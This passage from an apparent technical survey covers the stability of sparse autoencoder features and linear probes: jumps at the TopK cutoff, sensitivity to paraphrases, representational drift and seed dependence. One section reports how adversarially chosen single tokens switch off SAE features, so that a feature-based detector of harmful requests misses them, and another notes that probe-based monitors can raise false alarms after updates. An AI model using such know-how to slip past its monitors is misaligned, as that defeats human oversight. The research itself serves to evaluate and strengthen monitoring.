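Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity increases both radii, but the theory supports this only for the ℓ∞ radius, which limits the change to each pixel. Suppose W has a single row of length 1 and u = 1. A row that gives each of 100 pixels a weight of 0.1 has an ℓ₁ norm of 10, while a row that gives four pixels a weight of 0.5 has an ℓ₁ norm of 2. If each pixel can change by 0.01, the score can change by 0.1 with the dense row but only 0.02 with the sparse one. If the Euclidean norm of the whole change is limited instead, the two rows are equally sensitive because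 both have length 1. With several rows, ordinary PCA has the smallest operator norm possible for rows of length 1 because its rows are perpendicular. Sparse rows need not be perpendicular, so their operator norm can be larger.

The advantage under a per-pixel limit also depends on the margin m. A row that uses fewer pixels may separate the classes less well, and if m falls by the same factor as the ℓ₁ norm, the certified radius stays the same.

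The researchers put a small nonlinear network after the projection and attacked it under per-pixel and Euclidean limits, using MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10. They report that accuracy fell more slowly with sparse PCA than with ordinary PCA, while accuracy on unaltered images remained competitive. The smaller ℓ₁ norm could explain the slower decline under a per-pixel limit, but any advantage under a Euclidean limit must have another cause, such as the sparse projection discarding pixels that an attack would otherwise exploit.

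## Sparse autoencoder features at the selection cutoff

A LASSO code is continuous when it is unique, but in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the rule for selecting active features mainly determines whether they can appear or vanish suddenly.

### Encoder, selection rule and decoder

The encoder gives every feature a score. For a hidden representation x, the scores are

p = E(x − b₁) + b₂,

where E is a matrix with one row per feature, and b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors learned in training. A selection rule then turns the scores into the code z by setting most of them to zero. The entries of z are the features' coefficients, and a feature is active if its coefficient is not zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its coefficient and adds up the results:

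x̂ = Gz + b₁.

The columns of G are the features' directions, each of length 1. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x. The difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction residual.

Three selection rules are common:

- **ReLU** keeps every positive score.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest scores, as long as they are positive. One public set of TopK autoencoders for the small language model Pythia-70M has 32,768 features and keeps 16 of them for each token.
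- **JumpReLU** gives each feature its own learned threshold and keeps the score if it is above that threshold.

### Where the code jumps

Suppose features A, B and C have scores (5, 3.01, 3.00), and a small disturbance changes them to (5, 3.00, 3.02). The scores move by √(0.01² + 0.02²), or about 0.022.

| Selection rule | Code before | Code after | Distance the code moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (5, 3.01, 3.00) | (5, 3.00, 3.02) | 0.022 |
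| TopK with k = 2 | (5, 3.01, 0) | (5, 0, 3.02) | 4.26 |
| JumpReLU, every threshold at 2.5 | (5, 3.01, 3.00) | (5, 3.00, 3.02) | 0.022 |
| JumpReLU, every threshold at 3.005 | (5, 3.01, 0) | (5, 0, 3.02) | 4.26 |

Under TopK, the code moves about 190 times as far as the scores, because B's coefficient drops from 3.01 to zero while C's jumps from zero to 3.02. If B and C have scores 3 + ε and 3 and then swap them, the code moves about 3/ε times as far as the scores. This ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks and the two scores approach a tie, so a TopK code has no Lipschitz constant on any region that contains such a tie.

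A ReLU code never changes by more than the scores do. A feature can still switch on or off, but its coefficient is close to zero when it does. JumpReLU codes are just as smooth away from the thresholds, but a coefficient jumps when its score crosses its threshold. Whether a JumpReLU feature is active depends only on its own score and threshold, so one feature switching on does not force another to switch off.

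The reconstruction can also jump, whereas the LASSO reconstruction never moves further than its input does. When C replaces B, the reconstruction moves by about 3 times the distance between their directions, a jump of 4.2 if the directions are perpendicular and 1.3 if their cosine is 0.9. If B and C point in almost the same direction, the reconstruction hardly changes, even though one feature replaces another in the code.

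### The selection margin

A feature's **selection margin** is how far its score must move, with all other scores fixed, before the feature switches on or off. Let p₍ₖ₎ be the kth largest score and p₍ₖ₊₁₎ the next one. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, defines the margin of feature j in a TopK autoencoder as

pⱼ − max(p₍ₖ₊₁₎, 0) if the feature is active, and

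pⱼ − max(p₍ₖ₎, 0) if it is not.

Active features have positive margins and inactive ones have negative margins. In the example, the margins of A, B and C before the disturbance are 2.00, 0.01 and −0.01. With ReLU the margin is the score itself, and with JumpReLU it is the score minus the feature's threshold.

Under TopK, a feature can switch on or off without its score moving by its full margin, because the other scores move too. The same features are guaranteed to stay active if every score moves by less than half the gap between the kth score and the next one, and by less than the kth score itself. A change of length ν in x moves score j by at most ν times the length of row j of E. With rows of length 1 and a gap of 0.01, any change in x shorter than 0.005 leaves the active set unchanged.

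In trained autoencoders the gap is often tiny. On five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for Pythia models, Li found median gaps between 0.008 and 0.018, while the kth score was typically 6 to 15% of the largest score. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a median gap of only 0.0001 in an autoencoder that keeps 256 of 2,048 features. The two studies use different units, but keeping more features active also tends to bring neighbouring scores closer.

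Baker and Li also trained autoencoders that add independent random noise to every score before selection. They encoded the same token twice and compared the two sets of active features. The lowest noise level was at least 80 times the size of almost all the measured gaps. At that level, the two TopK codes shared about 45% of their features, and the two JumpReLU codes shared about 83%. At the highest level, the TopK codes shared 14%, barely more than the 12.5% expected by chance.

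The noise was large compared with both the scores and the gaps, so these results do not describe small disturbances. At one intermediate noise level, a quarter of the features that TopK selected had a score of zero before noise was added. The experiment also used only one language model, with a single layer.

### Removing one feature changes the next layer's selection

Li tested a more natural disturbance by setting the coefficient of one active feature at one layer to zero, which subtracts that feature's contribution from the residual stream. The model's next layer then processed the altered vector, and a second autoencoder encoded the result.

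Removing the feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders. Weakening it by a tenth changed which features were active in 19 to 25% of cases. These percentages count any change, however small. On one Pythia-70M pair, when the active features changed, an average of about two of the 16 were new.

When the selection changed, the few features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in the code. A switching feature's coefficient typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as its score.

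On a pair of ReLU autoencoders, at least one feature crossed zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. That pair was also trained differently and had many more active features per token, so the selection rule is not the only difference. The contrast is still expected mathematically, because a ReLU coefficient changes continuously as it crosses zero.

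The jumps matter for **attribution graphs**, which trace how features at one layer influence features at the next. Each entry is a derivative that estimates how much a later-layer score changes when an earlier-layer coefficient changes. The usual method applies these estimates only to features that were already active. In the example with A, B and C, it would correctly lower B's coefficient to 3.00 but would not show that C replaces B.

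Li's alternative, the margin graph, applies the estimated change to every score and then runs TopK again. On one Pythia-70M pair, this reduced the median error in the predicted code change from 74% to 12% of the true change. The improvement shrank as more features were removed at once, and when all 16 were removed, the margin graph was slightly worse than the usual method. Rerunning the model gives the exact answer and was faster on a GPU for every number of interventions Li timed.

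### Why more accurate codes predicted the output less accurately

If the margin graph predicts the code better, it should presumably also predict the model's behaviour better. Li tested this with prompts such as "The doctor near the tables", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are", and measured how much removing or weakening a feature changed the difference between the two verbs' scores. Li wrote each predicted code into the model at the later layer, kept the old reconstruction residual, and ran the rest of the model to get its output.

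| Code written into the model | Average error in the predicted change of the score difference |
|---|---|
| Code from before the intervention | 0.237 |
| Predicted code, old selection kept | 0.146 |
| Predicted code, features selected again | 0.285 |
| Exact code after the intervention | 0.269 |

The margin graph did worse than the usual method and worse than assuming nothing had changed. The exact code did almost as badly, so errors in predicting the code cannot be the problem.

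The cause is the old reconstruction residual. Suppose A, B and C have perpendicular directions and their scores are the three coordinates of x. The table shows how the earlier disturbance passes through the autoencoder.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden representation | (5, 3.01, 3.00) | (5, 3.00, 3.02) |
| Reconstruction from the code | (5, 3.01, 0) | (5, 0, 3.02) |
| Reconstruction residual | (0, 0, 3.00) | (0, 3.00, 0) |

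The hidden representation moves by 0.022, but the reconstruction moves by 4.26 and the residual by 4.24 in nearly the opposite direction. Combining the exact new code with the old residual gives (5, 0, 6.02), which counts C's direction twice and leaves out B's. Keeping the old selection gives (5, 3.00, 3.00), which differs from the new hidden representation by only 0.02.

The real autoencoders behaved similarly. When the selection changed, the features that switched typically contributed a change to the reconstruction 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the whole change in the hidden representation. The change in the residual cancelled the excess.

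The test covers one small model, one pair of layers and one grammatical task, but it illustrates that the code can jump without a jump in the model, which normally computes with x, not the code. The margin graph helps identify which features switch. To predict the output, one must also include the change in the residual, or else work directly with the hidden representation.

### Feature sensitivity

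People who interpret SAE features usually look at the texts on which a feature is most active. They may label it a watermelon feature if those texts all mention watermelons. The label is misleading if the feature fails to activate on many other texts about watermelons. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines **feature sensitivity** as the chance that a feature activates on texts similar to its known examples.

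Researchers gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. To check the method, they showed people some of the new texts that did not activate it. These people judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it. The failures therefore mostly reflect the features rather than poor imitations.

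Most features activated on most of the new texts, but some highly interpretable ones did not. In one large autoencoder, 82 of the 1,347 features with high interpretability scores activated on at most half of the new texts. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

Some failures may have causes other than small disturbances. Tian and colleagues mention feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" stays off because a more specific one such as "algebra" is active in its place. Finding out how often the cutoff is responsible requires comparing the same feature's score on two versions of a text.

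### Rare features and paraphrases

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, made that comparison with paraphrases. They trained TopK autoencoders on a middle layer of GPT-2 Small and took features active on an original text. In this study, sensitivity is the chance that such a feature is also active on a paraphrase.

The experiments used autoencoders with three different numbers of features and three values of k. The results are for rare features, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of a separate sample of activations.

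| Setting varied | Values | Average sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active features, k | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Total number of features | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Raising k made rare features less reliable, while the total number of features had little effect. Reconstruction improved over the same range, and in the largest autoencoders the mean squared error fell from 1.35 at k = 32 to 0.89 at k = 128. Someone choosing k by reconstruction error alone would therefore pick the setting with the least reliable rare features.

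Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to scores crowding together at the cutoff. As k increased, the share of texts whose kth and next largest scores differed by less than 0.01 rose from 10% to 54%. They also grouped features by margin, the difference between a feature's score on the original text and the kth largest score. The next table gives the results for k = 128.

| Margin on the original text | Share inactive on the paraphrase | Average rank on the original | Average rank on the paraphrase |
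|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | 94.1% | 120 | 156 |
| 0.16–0.34 | 89.6% | 104 | 133 |
| 0.34–0.56 | 83.0% | 88 | 120 |
| 0.56–0.88 | 67.7% | 72 | 99 |
| 0.88–1.31 | 44.7% | 56 | 80 |
| 1.31–2.10 | 20.3% | 41 | 57 |
| 2.10–4.47 | 8.0% | 26 | 38 |
| Above 4.47 | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |

Features far above the cutoff almost always survive a paraphrase and features close to it rarely do, but the table probably exaggerates the effect. It contains 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the study's 295 pairs of texts, so it seems to include features that were among the top 128 but were never active because their scores were zero or below. The study's summary statistic for the same layer also suggests a smaller effect. It gives a 73% chance that a feature that dropped out had a smaller margin than one that stayed, whereas the rates in the table imply about 90%.

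A feature's coefficient can also fall to zero without a jump. A feature becomes inactive either because others push it out of the top 128 or because its own score falls to zero. With k = 128, the 128th largest score is often negative, and then a feature becomes inactive only when its score falls to zero. In the fourth row of the table, the average rank on the paraphrase is 99, so many of the features that became inactive were probably still in the top 128. Their coefficients would have shrunk smoothly to zero, as in a ReLU autoencoder. Sensitivity counts this as a complete loss, however small the coefficient was.

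Huang and colleagues also departed from normal use by averaging the activations of all the tokens in a text before encoding them. The autoencoders had learned to reconstruct the activations of single tokens, so the effect might be larger or smaller when each token is encoded separately.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with the total number of features and rose with the number of active ones. But the two studies used different activations. Tian and colleagues left out features that activated too rarely to supply 15 examples, and two-thirds of their examples were each feature's strongest activations, which tend to have large margins. Huang and colleagues also counted weak activations, and a larger k admits more of them. Raising k could therefore make a feature more reliable on its clearest examples while adding many borderline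 activations that a paraphrase removes.

### Training features to survive a paraphrase

Huang and colleagues trained an autoencoder to leave a wider gap at the selection cutoff, which halved the share of texts with a gap below 0.01. But reconstruction error quadrupled, about a quarter of the features never activated, and the sensitivity of rare features fell by 15.6 percentage points. A wider gap evidently doesn't help if the scores become less consistent between a text and its paraphrase.

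Their preferred method targets the order of the scores. During training, it takes the features active on a text and compares their scores on the paraphrase with those of the eight features just below the cutoff. The training loss rises if an active feature's score does not exceed those eight scores by at least a small margin.

The method raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555, on 856 texts not used to design it. Reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. The share of texts with a small gap between scores at the cutoff did not change, but more of the same features stayed active.

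The gain depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the sensitivity of rare features was already 0.929, the method raised it by 1.7 points. In Gemma-2-9B it made no clear difference (0.647 before and 0.639 after). Even in GPT-2, a rare feature survived a paraphrase only slightly more than half the time with the method. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the more stable features are more useful for interpretation.

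### Changing a single word

Changing one word of a text can be enough to alter its sparse autoencoder code substantially. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced single tokens in short texts given to two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3-8B. They measured the overlap between the most active features before and after the replacement, at the last token of a short prompt that followed the text.

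Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap by about 30%, leaving between 66% and 73% depending on the autoencoder. Yet synonyms did not switch off any of the strongly active features that the researchers tracked individually. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that features with large margins almost always survive and most of the turnover is near the cutoff. Synonyms also did not switch on any of the inactive features that the researchers tracked, but this is weak evidence of stability because some of those features may never activate on any text.

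Tokens chosen to do as much damage as possible had a much larger effect. A single one reduced the overlap to 20–30%, and such tokens could switch off about 90% of the individual features the researchers targeted. A large margin therefore offers little protection against someone who can choose the token.

Li and colleagues argue that the autoencoders are at fault, because the language models' own activations had hardly changed. They base this on linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the activations. Each dataset had one probe that detected one property, such as whether a request was harmful or whether a headline was about business. After the attacks, the probes missed the property only 0 to 4.5 percentage points more often than before.

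One such probe cannot establish that the activations were stable, because it reads a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The activations could move a long way in other directions without changing the probe's output, just as the spare unit in the two-unit network did not affect the old decoder. The properties are also very broad. If changing a word turns a headline about banking into one about airlines, a good code should change even though the headline is still about business.

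The attacks on individual features suggest that the activations did move. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the type used for the Gemma models, a feature switches off only if its own score falls below its threshold. To switch it off, the activation must move by at least the feature's margin divided by the length of its row in E. If the row has length 1 and the margin is 5, the activation must move by at least 5. Switching off strongly active features therefore requires a substantial change in the activation, regardless of the probe's output.

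Comparing how far each attack moves the activation with the typical distance between activations of unrelated texts would separate the two explanations. If the activation barely moves while the overlap drops sharply, the selection rule is causing the drop. If the activation moves a long way, the code may reflect a real change in the model. In both cases, a single feature is an unreliable way to detect harmful requests, because one well-chosen word can switch it off while the request remains harmful.

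## Stability across training steps and training runs

Further training can also change a network's hidden layers. Developers fine-tune models and replace them with new versions, and researchers retrain the sparse autoencoders they use to study these models. A probe or feature label made on an earlier version is useful on the new one only if both versions represent things in much the same way.

### Drift, learning and forgetting

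*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines **representational drift** as a lasting change in how a network represents a task, without a change in its performance on that task. Under this definition, if performance improves or declines, the change is called learning or forgetting instead. Drift also has to accumulate over time, so fluctuation around a fixed average is not drift.

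Whether a change counts as drift therefore depends on how one measures performance. If a classifier's accuracy stays at 90% while its class scores change, it is drifting if performance means accuracy, but not if it means class scores. The linear networks described earlier, which moved among equally good weight settings, meet even the strict version of the definition.

The term comes from neuroscience. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed the same neurons for a month while mice ran a virtual maze they had already mastered. Of the neurons the researchers could identify on at least 15 days, only about 2% carried information about the type of trial on all of those days. Yet a fixed readout of the whole population performed above chance across days. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory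 environments* (2025) found drift in mice even when the environment and behaviour were highly reproducible, so variable surroundings do not explain such findings.

### What can stay fixed while single units change

Suppose three hidden units represent input a as (1, 0, 0) and input b as (0, 1, 0). An old probe computes h₁ − h₂, which gives 1 for a and −1 for b. The table shows four ways training might change the representations.

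| New representations of a and b | Similarity matrix | Plane that contains them | Old probe's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) | same | same | −1 and −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) | same | different | 0 and −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) | different | same | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1) | different | different | 1 and −1 |

A new probe could separate a from b in every row, but the old probe gives its original values only in the last row. Both population summaries have changed there, but only in directions that the old probe ignores. Something similar seems to happen in the mouse hippocampus. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* reports that the changes over 32 days were at right angles to the differences between contexts. A readout fitted at one time could therefore still identify the context weeks later.

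If the similarity matrix has not changed at all, a rotation or reflection relates the old representations to the new ones. One can estimate this transformation by running the same unlabelled inputs through both versions of the network, and then apply it to the probe. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested whether probes could move between six language models using only unlabelled text, and found that better alignment between models does not mean better probe transfer. An alignment that fits most of the activations well can still be wrong in the one direction the probe uses.

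### Constraining the outputs or the weights

A network that learns tasks one after another usually forgets the earlier ones, and methods for preventing this differ in what they keep stable. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, compared how much representations drift under these methods. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on 20 tasks in sequence, each with five ImageNet classes. After every task, they ran the same held-out images from the first task through the network and compared each image's activations with its earlier ones.

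| Method | What it constrains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | nothing | learned new tasks and quickly forgot old ones |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | weights that mattered for earlier tasks | representations almost frozen, new tasks learned poorly |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | the scores the previous network gives old classes, on new images | some forgetting, intermediate drift |
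| Replay | performance on stored examples of old tasks | best retention, steady drift |

The network with one weight per layer and output w₂w₁x shows why constraining weights is much stricter than constraining outputs. Moving (w₁, w₂) from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) changes the hidden activation but not the output, so a penalty on output changes is zero. EWC penalises the squared change in each weight, multiplied by that weight's importance. If both weights have an importance of 1, the sum is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. EWC penalises each weight's change separately, even when a change in one weight compensates for a change in another.

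The comparison does not isolate this effect, because the methods differed in how well they learned and remembered. The ImageNet experiment also used a very strong EWC penalty, and a weaker one would presumably have allowed more learning and more drift. Si and Qin therefore treat EWC as an extreme case and do not rank the methods.

Under replay, the similarities between images changed less than the activations themselves. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA between the old and new similarity matrices was 0.87 to 0.97 after one new task and about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19. The correlation between an image's old and new activations fell substantially over the same period. Much of the drift is therefore consistent with a rotation, though a CKA of 0.7 also allows for other changes.

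In the first stage, individual activation vectors changed more slowly than in later stages, but CKA was only about 0.64 even after a single new task. This may be because the first-stage vectors share a large common component, which would keep each image's old and new vectors similar. CKA subtracts the mean, so it would still reflect changes in the small differences between images.

Si and Qin found the same combination of stable performance and drift in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The networks had 256 hidden units and learned 18 simple cognitive tasks, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus. With replay, accuracy stayed at 95% or above on almost every earlier task, but after 17 further tasks, the correlation between old and new activity over a whole trial had fallen to 0.59. The average activity of the units was more stable (0.63) than the time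 course of single units (0.43). EWC and LwF did not work well enough in these networks for a comparison.

An old probe may fail even if the network retains its accuracy. Replay trains the final classification layer together with the hidden layers, so that layer can adjust to the drift, while the probe's weights stay fixed.

To limit drift in the old representation, Si and Qin ran a further experiment that added a penalty to replay for changes in the activations for first-task images. Stronger penalties reduced drift and preserved accuracy on the first task, but lowered accuracy on new ones. The penalty restricted changes in every direction. To keep a particular probe working, one could instead penalise only changes in that probe's output, which might reduce accuracy on new tasks less, but the experiment did not test this.

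### Old probes on new language models

Probes on language models have kept working surprisingly well after some model updates. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe prompts in four base models. He then applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from its base model, one tuned for chat and one distilled from a reasoning model. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the test set used for training the probes, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on another. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one.

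A probe can still separate the classes well after a rotation of this size. If the activations vary equally in all directions, a probe 35 degrees away from the best direction keeps cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation between the two classes. For classes three standard deviations apart, that lowers the AUC from 0.983 to 0.959.

However, a monitor's behavior can change even if its AUC is stable. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas a monitor normally raises an alarm when a score exceeds a fixed threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but the number of false alarms can increase sharply. The threshold therefore needs checking after an update even if the probe's direction does not.

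A probe's stability also depends on where in the text it reads the activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied probes for authorship before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. At the tokens of the text itself, probes trained on one version worked nearly as well on the other. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained and tested on the same version did worse after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one collection of texts. Retraining a probe cannot fully solve that problem, because the information has become harder to decode there.

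A probe's design also affects how well it works on later checkpoints. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes partway through a model's training to predict its performance on downstream tasks. One type, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final model, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

### Two autoencoders trained on the same activations

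Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add another source of variation because researchers train them separately from the model. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features even though the model has not changed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. Because the numbering of features is arbitrary, they matched features between two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

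Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even a "shared" feature may have moved noticeably. The threshold is still far above chance, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given direction.

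Some features without a partner were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted where it was active. The feature it was matched with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of longer words. An interpretable feature can therefore be missing from a second SAE, so failing to find a feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

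Shared initialization probably explains some reports of stable features. Paulo and Belrose learned that the public Gemma Scope SAEs all started from the same random seed, which probably helped other researchers match features between neighbouring layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) likewise attributes the stability of archetypal SAEs to shared initial weights.

### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

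Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, to measure the stability of individual features. For each feature, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a feature whose decoder direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

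The average chance of reappearing was about 75%, much higher than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia-160M. The two figures come from different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not also require the encoder directions to match.

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments. To compare their importance, the researchers removed either a random set of stable features or four times as many unstable ones from the reconstruction, then ran the rest of the model on the result. Removing the unstable features increased the model's loss much less than removing the stable ones. This increase is averaged over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still matter on the few tokens where it is active.

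The unstable features of different SAEs nevertheless lay in similar parts of the activation space. To see how this can happen, suppose that some activations vary equally in all directions of a plane. Three arrows set 120 degrees apart can describe any point in the plane as a sum of at most two of them with positive coefficients. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives an equally good dictionary. The closest arrows in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none match, but both sets span the same plane.

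Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in the same plane. SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among another SAE's unstable features.

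The unstable features fill more of the residual stream than the word "subspace" suggests. Their effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions they fill, was 59 to 65% of the residual stream's dimensions, compared with 80 to 81% for stable features. Even a randomly chosen subspace that large would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. There were also far fewer unstable features than stable ones, which by itself lowers their effective rank somewhat. The researchers say their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises from an arbitrary choice of axes.

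How an SAE selects its features also affects their stability, as these results for GPT-2 show.

| Selection rule | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an ℓ₁ penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At equal explained variance, JumpReLU had about a third as many unstable features as TopK, although both produce codes that jump at the cutoff. A code's sensitivity to small changes in the activations therefore does not necessarily match its dictionary's sensitivity to the random seed.

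Retraining an SAE does not invalidate labels on the old one. The old encoder and decoder still give the same features for the same activations, so a monitor built on them works as before until the model changes. But a label may not carry over to a new SAE, and it may not describe a unit that the model itself uses. A high-scoring automatic explanation is not enough to show that the model uses the unit, because Gerasimov and colleagues also obtained such explanations from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, where almost no features were stable.

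### Smaller and larger dictionaries

Penalising large weights during SAE training can make features more reproducible. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among features still in use, the share found in all three training runs rose from under 2% to about 35%.

But the penalty also eliminated most of the features. In the SAEs with 40 active features per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained in use. About 600 of these were shared, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty, so the number of reproducible features rose much less than their share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would give much the same result, but they did not train one.

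The remaining features were easier to use for steering the model's text, with the success rate rising from 6.3% to 13.0%. The 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid explanation. Counting those as failures would reduce it to 8.0%.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They prove that, under assumptions about sparsity and the data, larger dictionaries recover a growing set of the most common underlying features. In SAEs trained on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072.

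This is compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary, so a common core can persist while most of the rarer features depend on the seed. Peng and colleagues compared sizes and training data but did not measure how much the seed matters.

An old label may be inaccurate even when the features' directions match. Peng and colleagues looked for features that detect text beginning with the letter "a". The best feature in a dictionary of 512 pointed in almost the same direction as the best in a dictionary of 2,048. The first was active on 96% of the examples that began with "ab", but the second on only 24%, because the larger dictionary had a separate feature for "ab". Anyone transferring a label should therefore compare the two features' activations on the same texts as well as their directions, and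 allow for features near the cutoff that a paraphrase can switch off.
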